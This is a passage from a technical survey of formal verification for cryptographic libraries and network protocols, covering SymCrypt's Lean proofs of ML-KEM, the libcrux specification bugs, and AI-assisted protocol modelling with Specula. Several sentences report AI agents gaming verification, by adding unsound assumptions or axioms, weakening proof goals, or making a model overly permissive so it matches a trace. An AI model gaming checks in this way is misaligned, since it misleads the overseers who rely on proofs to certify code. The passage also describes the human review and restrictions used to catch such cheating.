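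AI agents wrote most of the proofs, in fixed stages. They first wrote a theorem statement for every Rust function and left the proofs blank. People and other agents reviewed the main statements before any agent started on the proofs. During the proof stage, agents could not edit the specification, the axioms or the Rust code without human approval. Ho and colleagues report that their agents, like those that worked on xv6, still tried to cheat, for instance by using unsound assumptions or weakening goals.

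Verifying ML-KEM's NTT code took about six months at the start of the project. By September 2026, an agent could formalize, implement and verify an entire new algorithm in about a week, followed by a few days of human review. The agents, the tools and the team's experience all improved during the project, so the speedup can't be attributed to any one of them. Ho and colleagues estimate that verification from scratch costs a few dollars per line of Rust. At three dollars a line, verifying ML-KEM would cost about $7,000.

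### Three hundred lines and what else to review

The table gives the size of some of the verified components in lines. The last row includes all of them.

| Component | Standard's text | Core specification | Rust | Proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHA-3 and SHAKE | 1,847 | 140 | 1,741 | 10,823 |
| ML-KEM | 3,628 | 308 | 2,349 | 25,389 |
| HPKE | 4,810 | 502 | 1,082 | 6,116 |
| Instruction models | – | 406 | 1,957 | 2,774 |
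| All components | 25,729 | 2,827 | 16,680 | 124,777 |

ML-KEM has 7.6 lines of Rust and 82 lines of proof for each line of specification. Across all components, the figures are 5.9 and 44. The abstract specification of seL4 is more than half as long as its C code. A cryptographic algorithm can need a lot of code to run fast, even when the function it computes has a short description. The proofs column leaves out 10,963 lines of lemma statements and supporting definitions for ML-KEM, but Lean checks those too, so nobody has to review them.

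The 308 lines are only part of what people must review. The theorem about each public function also needs checking. The one for decapsulation assumes a well-formed key and covers every way the function can end:

- If it reports success, the secret is the one the specification gives.
- If it reports an invalid argument, the ciphertext or the space for the secret has the wrong length.
- If it reports a memory failure, the computer has run out of memory.
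- It never reports any other error.

Without the second condition, a function that rejected every ciphertext would pass, much like the hash table whose insert operation could always refuse. A reviewer also has to check the assumption about the key, because a theorem about keys that never occur would be worthless. The theorems about creating and loading keys establish that this assumption holds. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* (2026) describes the project's automatically generated web pages, where developers who don't know Lean can read the conditions.

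Fast cryptographic code also uses *intrinsics*, Rust functions that each stand for a special processor instruction. One of them copies a 16-bit number into all sixteen slots of a large register. Ho and colleagues wrote 133 small models of these functions. Of these models, 122 are ordinary Rust code, mostly copied from the processor maker's pseudocode, and the researchers could test them against a real processor. The other 11 are axioms. For example, the axiom for Intel's instruction that performs one round of AES, the most common encryption standard, refers to that round in the Lean specification of AES.

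The table lists the axioms under specification and the Rust models under Rust, although the models are not part of the finished product. Together, the 1,957 lines of models and the 2,827 lines of specification and axioms make about 4,800 lines to review, not counting the public theorems and the models of Rust's standard library.

The proof's trusted base includes the Rust compiler, Aeneas and Charon, the tool that passes the compiler's output to Aeneas. The SymCrypt theorems don't cover timing. If a program takes longer for some secrets than for others, an attacker may be able to work out the secret, so SymCrypt's developers check for timing differences with separate tests.

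### Reuse within the project

SymCrypt has one version of the NTT for Arm's vector instructions, others for x86-64's, and a portable one for everything else, and all of them have to match the same Lean specification. The Rust compiler handles one type of processor at a time, so Charon runs it once for each type and merges the results, keeping one copy of any code they share. Where the versions differ, the merged Lean function chooses between them by processor type. The proof makes no assumption about that type, so it has to cover every version. A new version for another processor would need new proofs and perhaps new instruction models, but the specification would stay the same.

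ML-KEM uses another standard, SHA-3, a family of functions that turn any input into random-looking bytes. The Lean specification of ML-KEM likewise calls the Lean specification of SHA-3, so the proof must show that the Rust code for ML-KEM uses the Rust code for SHA-3 correctly.

This link helped with proving that one of ML-KEM's loops ends, which could not be done from the ML-KEM code alone. The loop fills arrays with random-looking coefficients. It takes three bytes at a time from SHA-3, splits them into two numbers from 0 to 4,095, keeps those below 3,329 and discards the rest. About 81% of the numbers are small enough, so the loop normally ends quickly, but nothing obvious stops it from running forever. Without a proof that it ends, every theorem about ML-KEM would need the condition that the program finishes.

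The proof that the loop terminates is based on an argument by Barbosa and Schwabe. Keccak, the function inside SHA-3, is a permutation of a finite set of states, so repeating it must eventually return to the starting state, though this could take extremely long. The starting state contains 43 groups of three zero bytes. Each group gives two zeros, which the loop accepts, so each cycle supplies at least 86 coefficients, and three cycles are enough to fill an array of 256. An agent wrote the 1,400-line proof in less than an hour, and the researchers then generalized the result for three similar loops in ML-DSA, a standard for digital signatures.

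HPKE, a standard for encrypting a message to someone's public key, combines ML-KEM with SHA-3, AES and several other algorithms. Its proof has 5.7 lines per line of Rust, about half of ML-KEM's 10.8. Reuse probably explains some of the difference, but HPKE also has far less difficult arithmetic of its own.

### Bugs the proofs found

SHA-3 produces its output in groups of eight bytes. If a program asks for three bytes and later asks for more, SymCrypt should first return the remaining five and then continue with whole groups. The Rust code instead wrote the whole groups at the start of the output, on top of the five bytes. A program that requests all its output at once never triggers the bug, but ML-KEM and ML-DSA make repeated requests. An agent could not complete the proof for this case, and it drafted a bug report with a one-line fix. SymCrypt's developers had found the same bug independently,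 by differential testing.

The researchers found only minor flaws in ML-KEM itself. In one case, a check in the NTT code wrongly required a number to be less than 3,329, and an agent found that a correct calculation could produce exactly 3,329. An outside audit also found this flaw.

The most dangerous bug was in code for FrodoKEM, a more conservative alternative to ML-KEM. During decapsulation, both methods rebuild the ciphertext from the recovered message and compare it with the one received. If they differ, someone may have tampered with it, so the program must return an unrelated secret that reveals nothing. The comparison should return 255 if the ciphertexts are equal and 0 otherwise.

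The code collects every bit in which they differ into a 16-bit number d, computes d − 1 as a 32-bit number, shifts it right by 8 places and keeps the last 8 bits. If d is 0, subtracting 1 wraps around to all ones, which gives the correct result, 255. But if d is 257, then d − 1 is 256, and shifting it by 8 places gives 1 instead of 0, so the returned value depends partly on the real secret. Shifting by 16 places fixes the bug, because d − 1 fits in 16 bits whenever d is not zero. After that change, Lean proved the function correct automatically.

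The proofs also showed that several remainder calculations and loops were unnecessary, so the researchers removed them. In tests by Ho and colleagues, the verified Rust version of ML-KEM ran encapsulation and decapsulation 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast as SymCrypt's C version, mainly because it uses vector instructions. By July 2026, Microsoft was using the verified ML-KEM and SHA-3 code in preview builds of Windows.

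### Five formal treatments of one standard

At least four other projects have verified implementations of ML-KEM: Formosa, an academic collaboration; the company Cryspen's libcrux, a library that Firefox and Signal use; mlkem-native, an open-source implementation that Amazon helped write and includes in its library AWS-LC; and Apple's library corecrypto.

| Project | Specification of ML-KEM | Verified code | What the proofs cover |
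|---|---|---|---|
| Formosa | EasyCrypt | Jasmin, a language close to assembly | Correct results, no timing leaks, security of ML-KEM |
| libcrux | F* | Rust | Correct results and no crashes, for most of the code |
| mlkem-native | HOL Light, assembly routines only | C and assembly | C: memory safety and no overflows. Assembly: correct results, no timing leaks |
| corecrypto | Isabelle | C and Arm assembly | Correct results |
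| SymCrypt | Lean | Rust | Correct results and no crashes |

The projects chose tools to suit their code and the properties they wanted to prove. EasyCrypt is built for proofs about attackers and probabilities. In *Verifying Libcrux's ML-KEM*, Bhargavan, Franceschino and colleagues (2024) used a tool that translates Rust into F*. In *A blueprint for formal verification of Apple corecrypto* (2026), Apple says that most existing verified implementations didn't meet its needs. Some tools did not support Arm's 64-bit instructions, and others checked C or assembly but not the two together. Apple already used Isabelle to verify hardware, so its engineers translated FIPS 203 into Isabelle by hand.

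Writing the specification again takes little work. The Lean version has 308 lines, and Barbosa and colleagues describe a Python version with 323. Most of the duplicated work is in the proofs, their supporting libraries and the models of processor instructions. Apple's proofs took more than 50,000 steps and a new set of Isabelle libraries, none of which works in Lean. Apple, SymCrypt and mlkem-native also each use their own model of Arm instructions, separate from the official one in Sail.

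Duplication also makes it hard to combine results. Formosa proved that an attacker who can have other ciphertexts decapsulated still cannot distinguish the hidden secret from a random one. (The proof assumes that a certain mathematical problem is hard, and it doesn't yet cover attackers with quantum computers.) That theorem is about Formosa's EasyCrypt specification. To apply it to SymCrypt, three things must hold:

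- SymCrypt's Rust code matches the Lean specification.
- The Lean specification matches the EasyCrypt one.
- The EasyCrypt specification is secure.

Ho and colleagues proved the first and Almeida and colleagues the third, but neither proof covers the second. A small mismatch in the second could matter. Almeida and colleagues recount that early versions of Kyber correctly returned the unrelated secret after tampering, but also returned an error code. The security proofs did not allow for the error code, so they did not apply to those versions.

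Similar gaps can appear inside a single project. The soundness document of mlkem-native gives the example of the NTT for Arm. The assembly proof, in HOL Light, shows that if the input coefficients are at most 8,191 in absolute value, the output is correct and its coefficients are at most 23,594 in absolute value. The tool that checks the C code cannot read HOL Light, so the developers copied the bounds into a second specification by hand. They rely on comments in both files and on tests to keep the two consistent. The project has no formal specification of ML-KEM as a whole, and the developers test, rather than prove, that the C code gives correct results.

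In return, users get several independent interpretations of the standard. One team's misreading is unlikely to appear in all five specifications, so comparing them can reveal it. Researchers did later find errors in the libcrux specification. The projects also cover different risks. Formosa's proofs address timing leaks and attackers, which SymCrypt's do not. SymCrypt's proofs apply to ordinary Rust that a product team can maintain.

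Projects can keep some of these benefits with less repeated work by sharing the verified code itself. According to *AWS-LC deploying formally verified PQ crypto at scale* (Kostic, 2026), mlkem-native is also the default version of ML-KEM in libOQS, another open-source library. Projects can also use existing proofs as templates. *Formally Verified Post-Quantum Cryptography at Scale* (Kostic and Chapman, 2026) describes giving Claude the ML-KEM code for the NTT, its proof and the corresponding ML-DSA code, and asking for the missing proof. Claude's draft needed corrections, but Kostic and Chapman had verified ML-DSA's NTT and its inverse within two weeks.

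Others have tried to share the specification. *cryptol specs*, a collection by Galois, is meant to give every tool one standard description of each algorithm. But its language, Cryptol, has no natural way to express ML-KEM's sampling loops, so that part cannot follow the standard line by line. Bhargavan, Barbosa and colleagues (2024) propose writing each specification once in hacspec, a small subset of Rust, and translating it into F*, Rocq and EasyCrypt. They also ask whether NIST should put formal specifications in the standards themselves, as WebAssembly's standards body does.

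An official formal version would also help when a standard changes. NIST plans to correct an issue in a future revision of FIPS 203 (*Dependency-Aware ROM/CBD Correctness Bounds for ML-KEM-768 at the Heuristic Failure Scale*, 2026). Each project will then have to compare the new text with its own specification, even if nothing in the specification needs to change.

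## Errors inside a shared specification: the libcrux case

In February 2026, Nadim Kobeissi of Symbolic Software, a company that audits cryptography, began publishing reports of bugs in libcrux, the verified Rust library that supplies Signal's ML-KEM code. He also found bugs in hpke-rs, a companion library that implements HPKE. Cryspen, which Symbolic Software's later texts call CE Labs, develops both libraries. It had promoted libcrux as offering "the highest level of assurance", according to Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* (2026).

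*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) reports thirteen vulnerabilities, eleven of them new. Nine were in unverified code. The other four were in the specifications and proofs, which most users of a verified library rely on without reading.

### Bugs in the unverified code

Most of the nine were ordinary programming mistakes. For example, hpke-rs numbered its messages with a 32-bit counter and used each number to make a value that must never repeat under the same key. After about 4.3 billion messages, the counter silently returned to zero and the values repeated, which can let an attacker read or forge messages.

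Another bug was in libcrux's code for checking ML-DSA signatures. In the smallest version of ML-DSA, a verifier must reject a signature if any number in one part of it reaches 130,994 in absolute value. The code doubled one constant, which raised the limit to 262,066. The numbers being checked can never exceed 131,072 in absolute value, so the check never rejected anything. Symbolic Software's *Even More Bugs in Cryspen's libcrux* (2026) explains that a dishonest signer could therefore make signatures that libcrux accepted and other libraries refused.

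A third bug, a byte-order error, caused decryption failures in Signal. These bugs could harm users, but the proofs had never covered the code that contained them.

### Four mistakes in the specifications and proofs

In the other four cases, the deployed code was right. Three of them concern ML-KEM, and Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* describes them in detail.

The specification used the wrong rounding constant for decompression. ML-KEM shortens its ciphertexts by rounding. To compress a number x to d bits, it calculates 2ᵈx/3,329 and rounds to the nearest whole number. To decompress a d-bit number y, it calculates 3,329y/2ᵈ and rounds again. A program can do this rounding by adding half the divisor before dividing, then dropping the remainder. Compression should therefore add 1,664, which is half of 3,329 rounded down, and decompression should add half of 2ᵈ.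 The specification added 1,664 in both. With d = 4, decompressing 1 should give (3,329 + 8)/16, which rounds down to 208. The specification gave (3,329 + 1,664)/16, which rounds down to 312.

**The missing inverse transform.** After multiplying polynomials with the NTT, ML-KEM must reverse the transform before adding the product to an ordinary polynomial. The specification of encryption left out this step for one part of the ciphertext. In the earlier two-coefficient example, the product 1 + 7X had the transform (10, 5). Adding 2 + X to the product gives 3 + 8X. Adding the coefficients of 2 + X to the transform instead gives (12, 6), which is neither the right polynomial nor its transform. The Rust code reversed the transform, and so did the specification of decryption, thirty lines further down.

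In libcrux's serialization code, one function unpacks 12-bit numbers from a string of bytes, so its results range from 0 to 4,095. A lemma used in its proof stated that every result fits in a single bit. The developer had apparently copied the lemma from the 1-bit version of the function without changing the bound.

The ML-DSA proofs use a model of Intel's AVX2 vector instructions. In that model, the function meant to multiply x by y returned x², so 3 × 5 was 9. The running program uses the processor's real instructions, so this mistake did not change any signatures.

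Outside tests also suggest that the ML-KEM code was correct. The blogger bshastry (2026) compared five ML-KEM libraries, including libcrux, across about 181 million calls and found no disagreement.

### Why the proof checker did not object

When the code is right and the specification is wrong, no proof can show that they match. A proof that the decompression code returns 312 would fail because the code returns 208. The proofs therefore could not have been completed, although Symbolic Software argues that, even if completed, they would only have shown the code correct against the wrong definition. Attempting them would have exposed both the wrong constant and the missing transform.

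In its build settings, Cryspen set F*, the proof tool, to *admit* the proofs connecting the encryption code to the specification, which means accepting them without checking.

F* also accepted the serialization lemma without checking it, because its file was on a list of slow modules that the default settings skipped. Symbolic Software found no automatic run in the repository that turned on these checks. Cryspen's status page listed the file as fully verified, although a comment in the file described its status as "lax".

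A full run of every proof could have missed the multiplication mistake. One setting hid the definition x · x from the solver. The solver instead used about five properties, such as that multiplying by zero gives zero, which the developers had declared without proof and F* treats as axioms. These axioms describe ordinary multiplication, so they contradict the definition. For x = 3 and y = 0, the definition gives 9 and the zero axiom gives 0.

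Anything follows from a contradiction, and Symbolic Software concludes that all the ML-DSA proofs for AVX2 rest on a false foundation. The practical damage may be smaller, because a proof that uses only the axioms, not the definition, would still work after someone corrected x · x to x · y. But if a proof used the definition together with the axioms, F* could accept a false theorem.

### The developers' reply

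Karthikeyan Bhargavan, Cryspen's chief research scientist, replied to the first findings on 12 February, before Symbolic Software had published any of the four mistakes above. In *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026), he argues that verification rules out whole classes of bugs in the code it covers, so reviewers can concentrate on the rest. Verification does not make a library free of bugs, and users still have to trust the compiler, the proof tools and any unverified code.

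Experience with HACL*, the older library he helped develop, supports this. Its 245,000 lines of verified F* code produce 135,000 lines of C and assembly, supported by another 1,800 lines of unverified C. In nine years of use, most of the bugs were in unverified support code of this kind. The developers twice found a bug in a specification.

Bhargavan described libcrux as a young library that was only partly verified, and took responsibility for a bug in code that stands in for a missing processor instruction. But he wrote that nobody had found a bug in the verified code. Symbolic Software had published the three ML-KEM mistakes by 17 February, and it added the multiplication mistake two days later.

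The two sides also disagree about how often the proofs run. Bhargavan says every change must pass verification again before Cryspen accepts it. Both accounts could be true if the automatic run took place but treated the slow modules as proved without checking them.

Cryspen fixed the signature-limit bug and another ML-DSA bug on 4 March and credited their discoverer. Symbolic Software's update two days later lists no fix for the multiplication specification. Symbolic Software says Cryspen had blocked its GitHub account and closed its proposed fixes, then merged the same changes itself. flyingpenguin's *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*, a blog post strongly critical of Cryspen, reports that Bhargavan later conceded to The Register that "we did not do great with these advisories". Cryspen then submitted its own security advisories.

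### The same risks at AWS

Kobeissi compared libcrux with Amazon's verified cryptography and found the same types of failure in both. The projects differed in how clearly they documented their limits and how consistently they ran their proofs.

In 2024, AWS stated in its documentation that it had verified only some algorithms, and only on certain platforms. It listed the caveats for each. For AES-GCM, a widely used encryption method, the proofs covered only data whose length is a multiple of 16 bytes. Some other proofs relied on facts assumed without proof. AWS ran its checks on every change to the library.

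The developers of s2n-bignum, the library behind much of Amazon's verified assembly code, list eleven risks to their proofs, starting with a wrong specification. They consider this unlikely for arithmetic, where a specification can be as short as "m × n modulo p". They are less confident about newer functions such as SHA-3, whose specifications look more like programs.

The comparison is inexact because Amazon has not formally specified ML-KEM as a whole. Amazon therefore could not make libcrux's encryption mistake, but it also proves less about the algorithm than Cryspen set out to prove.

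### How reuse spreads and exposes mistakes

A mistake in a shared definition or lemma affects every proof that depends on it, and the people who wrote those proofs may not know about it. *Function Contracts and Beyond* (2026) examines an AI-written attempt to prove memory safety for SHA-256 code. The AI's own files contained no admitted steps, but its proofs depended on an unproved lemma in VST, a shared toolkit for verifying C programs. A search of the project's files would have missed that lemma. Rocq's list of a theorem's assumptions, which revealed the axiom the agent added in the xv6 proof, also includes assumptions from installed libraries.

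AI makes it cheap to write many more proofs that rely on the same specifications. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) presents CryptoProver, which writes proofs using a library of specifications and axioms that it must not change. It produced the internal specifications and proofs for a full verification in 11.4 hours, for $467. The ban on changing the library stops the AI from weakening a definition to finish a proof, but a mistake in the library can affect every verification that uses it.

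Sharing a specification also lets several projects benefit from the same tests. The mlkem-native developers use s2n-bignum's processor models without testing them against hardware themselves. They rely on s2n-bignum's automatic tests, which run for 30 minutes on eight cores and compare the models' results on random instructions with those of a real processor.

More users also give a mistake more chances to come to light. Suppose that each project using a specification has an independent chance p of noticing a particular mistake. The chance that it stays hidden from all N projects is

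(1 − p)ᴺ.

If each project independently has a 10% chance of catching a mistake in the shared specification, the mistake has a 90% chance of going undetected after one project, 35% after ten and 4% after thirty. Real projects are less independent, since they often use the same tools and skip the same checks.

Only people who use the specification count towards N. Signal's roughly 40 million daily users (bshastry, *Roughly one in twelve*) do not count, because their phones run the Rust code, and running it cannot reveal a mistake in a separate specification. The two mistakes in the ML-KEM specification lasted 18 months, from August 2024. By contrast, the page-table bug in the Sail RISC-V model was found because a proof that used the model got stuck.

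Readers can find such mistakes too. Symbolic Software found all four within a week of Bhargavan's reply. Red Sky Alliance's *When Computer-Proven Security Leaves Room for Doubt* summarizes an audit method from Kobeissi's paper. Using only a text editor and command-line tools, an auditor looks for code that the build settings exempt from proof, compares the specification with the published standard, confirms that the solver really runs, and checks the project's public claims against its settings.

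### Which checks would have caught the mistakes

The table applies four remedies to the four mistakes.

| Check | Decompression constant | Missing inverse transform | Serialization lemma | Multiplication specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running the specification on official test vectors | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Proving that decryption reverses encryption | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Running every proof in full | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
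| Comparing independent formalizations | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, with another processor model |

Cryspen already ran standard test vectors on the Rust code, which passed because it was correct. Finding an error in the specification required running the vectors on the specification itself, as SymCrypt's developers did with theirs. Bhargavan writes that Cryspen is experimenting with specifications written in Rust, which should make this easier. ML-KEM's official vectors would not have exposed the multiplication mistake, which is in a model of Intel's instructions used for ML-DSA. Finding that mistake required testing the model against a processor, and a single multiplication such as 3 × 5 would have been enough.

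Whether a round-trip proof catches an error depends on which round trip it checks. An obvious choice is to decompress a number and compress it again, which should return the original, but the wrong specification passes this check. For example, it decompresses 1 to 312, and compressing 312 gives (16 × 312 + 1,664)/3,329, which is 1 after dropping the remainder. Every other input is also recovered. If z is the wrongly decompressed value of y, then 2ᵈz is at most 3,329y + 1,664 and falls short of it by less than 2ᵈ, because the remainder was dropped. Compression adds 1,664, so the total is between 3,329y + 3,329 − 2ᵈ and 3,329y + 3,328. ML-KEM compresses to at most 11 bits, so 2ᵈ is at most 2,048, and dividing the total by 3,329 and dropping the remainder always gives y.

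Compressing a number and then decompressing it exposes the mistake, if the theorem limits the rounding error. With d = 4, this should never change a number by more than 104. The number 105 compresses to 1, which should decompress to 208, a change of 103. The wrong specification returns 312, a change of 207.

A round-trip check of encryption followed by decryption also exposes the error. ML-KEM should encode a message bit as 0 or 1,665, and decryption reads any value from 833 to 2,496 as a 1. The wrong specification encodes the bits as 832 and 2,496, so adding 1 to either value flips the bit. Since encryption deliberately adds random errors, nobody could prove that decryption almost always recovers the message. Attempting such a proof can also reveal other problems. Kreuzer (2022), in *Verification of the (1–δ)-Correctness Proof of CRYSTALS-KYBER with Number Theoretic Transform*, found that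 the existing argument for Kyber needed an extra condition on the modulus, which Kyber's modulus of 3,329 happens to satisfy.

Continuous integration, which runs checks automatically whenever someone changes the code, would have caught three of the four mistakes if it had not accepted any proofs unchecked. Where developers have not finished a proof, it can only report that the proof is missing, and it cannot test an axiom. To catch the multiplication mistake inside F*, the developers would have had to prove the five or so properties from the definition, and the proof that x × 0 = 0 would have failed.

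Comparing libcrux's specification with another formalization of ML-KEM would have revealed the specification's two mistakes. But the serialization lemma describes an internal function of libcrux, so other projects contain nothing to compare it with.

The HACL* bugs were more dangerous because they were in the code as well as the two specifications, so the developers had to correct both and change the proofs. When code and specification contain the same mistake, every proof can still pass, so the mistake has to be found through test vectors or someone else's reading of the standard.

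## Network and distributed protocols: TCP, QUIC, TLS and consensus

Network protocols leave many more choices to the implementer than ML-KEM's standard, which determines every byte of the output once the random inputs are fixed. Two computers that follow TCP, the protocol that carries email and much of the web, may send different packets at different times and both be correct. A shared specification has to allow all of the correct behaviours and rule out the wrong ones.

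"Protocol specification" can mean three things. An *endpoint specification* defines which messages one machine may send and how its state changes when a message arrives. A *security specification* defines what an attacker must not be able to do, such as learn a key two machines agreed on. A *service specification* defines what users can expect from a group of machines, for example that five servers keep one agreed log of commands even if two crash. Meeting one of these does not guarantee the others. Two machines may exchange only permitted messages and still reveal their key if the protocol itself is flawed.

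### A specification of TCP that allows many behaviours

The official descriptions of TCP are prose documents from the IETF, the body that standardizes internet protocols, and they sometimes contradict themselves. *It Takes a Village* (Basin, Foster and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from the 1981 standard. Suppose a machine has sent a SYN, the message that opens a connection, and then receives one from the other machine. A diagram shows it replying with an ACK (an acknowledgement), but an example nine pages later shows it replying with both a SYN and an ACK. The IETF corrected the diagram in 1989.

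Programmers therefore also rely on what existing systems do. In *Engineering with Logic*, Bishop, Fairbairn and colleagues specified that behaviour in HOL4 for TCP, the simpler protocol UDP, and the sockets interface, through which programs use both. They drafted the specification from the documents and source code, then compared it with several thousand traces from real machines. When it ruled out something a machine had done, they either corrected the specification or recorded a bug. FreeBSD 4.6, released in 2002, could still answer the SYN in the example above with only an ACK.

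The sockets interface shows why the specification has to be loose. Before a program can communicate, it calls `socket()`, and the operating system returns a number for the program to use in later calls. Unix systems typically return the next free number, while Windows may return any unused one. If *used* is the set of numbers already taken, the rule for both is roughly:

if n ∉ used, the call may return n, and *used* becomes used ∪ {n}.

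This rule is precise even though it does not determine n. TCP also leaves each machine some freedom over timing, the numbers it uses to label data, and how much data it accepts at once.

An ordinary reference implementation used as the test oracle would make one choice and reject all the others, so Bishop and colleagues built a checker that treats each unknown choice as a symbol and collects the conditions it must meet. Suppose file descriptors 3 and 4 are in use when a program calls `socket()`. The checker calls the new descriptor n and records that n is neither 3 nor 4. If the trace then shows the call returning 7, the checker sets n to 7 and continues. If the call returns 4, no value of n fits, and the checker rejects this explanation of the trace.

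Some choices affect the trace only many steps later, and some steps inside the machine leave no record at all. The checker may therefore have to guess which rule applied. If the guess leads to a contradiction, it goes back and tries another. Let l₁ to lₙ be the recorded events. The specification allows the trace if there is some sequence of machine states

h₀ –l₁→ h₁ –l₂→ … –lₙ→ hₙ

in which every step follows a rule, with any hidden steps filled in between. The checker runs inside HOL4, so each trace it accepts comes with a machine-checked proof that the specification allows it. A failure is less conclusive, since the checker may simply have run out of memory.

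For UDP, the researchers used traces from FreeBSD, Linux and Windows XP, and the checker accepted 2,526 of 2,603 (97%). For TCP, they concentrated on FreeBSD, which could record some of its internal state, so the checker had less to infer. It accepted 1,004 of 1,095 traces (92%). Of the 91 failures, 42 came from limits of the checker, 6 from faulty tests and 43 from about twenty problems in the specification that the team did not have the staff to fix.

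These tests can expose a specification that forbids too much, but a specification that allowed everything would have passed them all. To find out whether the specification is strong enough, people have to build on it, and a few have. Working with the group, Compton verified a simple algorithm on an early version of the UDP model, and Ridge verified part of a distributed system on a simplified version of the TCP model. Li and Zdancewic, who were not part of the project, based a TCP server in Haskell closely on the specification, and the company Galois developed it further.

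The project took about 11 person-years, much of it spent on tools and ways of writing the rules. Between 2015 and 2018, researchers updated the specification for FreeBSD 12. After minor changes, the specification accepted the traces from all 115 tests they took from FreeBSD's own collection, the first tests that its developers had not written. The researchers had to switch off one TCP feature that FreeBSD now uses, because the specification did not cover it. Very few projects have used the specification, even though TCP runs on almost every computer.

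### Testing both ends of QUIC

QUIC is a newer protocol that does the work of TCP and also encrypts the traffic. McMillan and Zuck (2019), in *Formal specification and testing of QUIC*, specified a draft of it in Ivy, a language for describing and testing protocols. One rule is that a machine must never use the same packet number twice at the same level of encryption. Leaving out the encryption levels, it looks like this:

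```
before packet(source, number):
  require not used(source, number)
  used(source, number) := true
```

The rule can check the packets that a real server sends. A solver can also use it with the other rules to generate random packets that a client is allowed to send. The tester then acts as the client to test a real server. The same specification can also be used to test clients, with the tester acting as the server.

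Generating packets helps find rules that are too loose, which checking recorded traces cannot do. Suppose the specification allows a client message that no server can handle. If existing clients never send that message, no recorded trace will contain it, but the tester may send it, and the server may then crash or report an error. Someone then has to decide whether the server is wrong or the rule for clients is too loose. This gives the specification some of the two-sided use that DeepSpec called for, without a proof.

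McMillan and Zuck tested servers from four QUIC implementations, one of them only briefly, and found 27 errors, 12 of which were crashes. One server would have stopped transferring data after 4 GB because a number overflowed, and another leaked information much as OpenSSL did with the Heartbleed bug. The tests also exposed a way for an outsider to disrupt connections, which led to a change in the draft standard.

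Much of the draft could not be turned into tests because it describes events inside a machine that leave no clear sign on the network. For example, a client must switch to the identifier chosen by the server once it has received the server's first packet. An observer cannot tell exactly when the client processed that packet, so the specification applies the rule only to client packets that must have been sent afterwards, such as those that acknowledge a packet from the server. Another requirement, that a certain identifier be "unpredictable", has no general test.

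Other groups have reused this work. *Verifying QUIC implementations using Ivy* (2025) extends the specification from draft 18 of the standard to draft 29 and applies it to seven implementations, testing clients as well as servers. Galois repeated the original testing and described it in *QUIC Testing, a Quick Replication*.

### Security models of TLS 1.3

The TLS protocol encrypts most web traffic. Its current version, 1.3, went through 28 drafts, and researchers analysed some of them while the design could still change. The table lists the work that Basin and colleagues describe.

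| Tool | Version of TLS 1.3 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ProVerif | Draft 18 | Analysis covering known and previously unpublished vulnerabilities |
| CryptoVerif | Draft 18 | First machine-checked cryptographic proof for a model of this draft |
| Tamarin | Draft 21 | Check of the draft's security requirements, which exposed a problem with authentication |
| F* | Final standard | Verified implementation of the part that encrypts data |

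In ProVerif and Tamarin, an attacker cannot break encryption without the key, and the tools search for attacks that combine, replay or alter messages. CryptoVerif instead uses explicit assumptions about how hard the encryption is to break.

The main users of this work were the designers of TLS. The Tamarin analysis had a strong influence on the final draft, so everyone who uses TLS 1.3 benefits from it. The models themselves are harder to reuse. Basin and colleagues write that each tool usually has its own language, so models made with different tools cannot be shared or linked. QUIC uses a modified version of the TLS 1.3 handshake, but McMillan and Zuck's tester runs an ordinary TLS implementation rather than building on any of these models. A proof about the original handshake would not automatically cover QUIC's version.

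Formalizing a security protocol may take less work than understanding its standard. For the protocol that 5G phones use to agree on a key with their network, researchers spent several person-months understanding the standard and relatively little time formalizing it. They found a flaw that could have caused one customer to be billed for another's usage, and the standards body fixed it. A shared model would save later users most of the work of interpreting the standard.

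### When the code departs from the protocol

Companies often keep copies of their data on several servers, which must agree on the order of changes. Raft is a popular protocol for this. The servers elect a leader, which adds each command to a log and sends it to the others. The command is *committed* once a majority has stored it. A new leader needs votes from a majority, and any two majorities share at least one server. Servers vote only for a candidate whose log is not behind their own, so a new leader always has every committed command.

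This argument assumes that servers do not lose what they have stored. MongoDB, a widely used database, follows Raft but has a faster setting that counts a command as committed once a majority of servers hold it in memory, before they write it to disk. If two of three servers hold a command only in memory and both lose power, the command can disappear even though the database reported it as committed. MongoDB's developers chose this trade-off. The Raft proof remains correct but does not apply to MongoDB with this setting.

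Production code also has to handle many things that the protocol's formal description leaves out. In *Finding bugs in Raft implementations*, the testing company Antithesis argues that real code is only as reliable as its programmers' assumptions, even when the core design has been verified.

*Specula* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by using AI agents to write a separate model of each system in TLA+, a language that describes a system as states and steps. A *model checker* then searches possible sequences of steps for one that breaks an invariant. The agents infer the invariants from the code, documentation, tests and bug reports, and must give evidence for each one. For etcd, another system that uses Raft, one invariant is that committed entries are on disk. For MongoDB, the agents found the change that introduced the faster setting and required only that a server have the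 entry in its own log.

The agents check each model against traces from the real code, much as Bishop and colleagues did with TCP. An agent can cheat on this check by making the model too permissive. While repairing a model of Kudu, one agent let a server overwrite the end of its log whenever a message arrived. The model matched the recorded trace but allowed a delayed message to erase a committed entry. The model checker found the mistake, and the corrected model erases entries only when they conflict with the message. When the model checker finds a possible bug, the agents have to reproduce it in the real code.

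Cheng and colleagues applied Specula to 48 systems, 36 distributed and 12 concurrent. It found 249 bugs, of which 207 were new. They had reported 89, and developers had confirmed 68 and fixed 24. One bug was in HashiCorp's Raft library, where a leader with a stalled disk could keep signalling to the other servers that it was alive, so they never elected a replacement and the group could not commit anything.

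On five of the systems, Specula found 62 bugs with Claude Opus 4.8, 10 with the weaker Sonnet 4.6, and none with Haiku 4.5. On the same systems, Claude Code found two bugs on its own and three with standard TLA+ tools. Cheng and colleagues do not claim that the systems are otherwise correct, because the agents may leave out behaviour or miss an invariant.

### Sharing the service and leaving the algorithm free

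More than a dozen of the 48 systems implement Raft, but each had its own model. Only 21% of the invariants came from the protocols, and the rest concerned the particular code. A check took a median of 3.7 hours and cost $57, so there is less need to share models just to save the work of writing them.

But a model like this describes only what one version of the code does. People who build on a system need to know what it will continue to do, and a service specification can state that. For example, it can require that the agreed list of commands grow only at the end, and that the list of commands each server has carried out be an initial part of the agreed list. If the agreed list is "set x to 1, set x to 2", a server may have carried out neither command, the first, or both, but never only the second.

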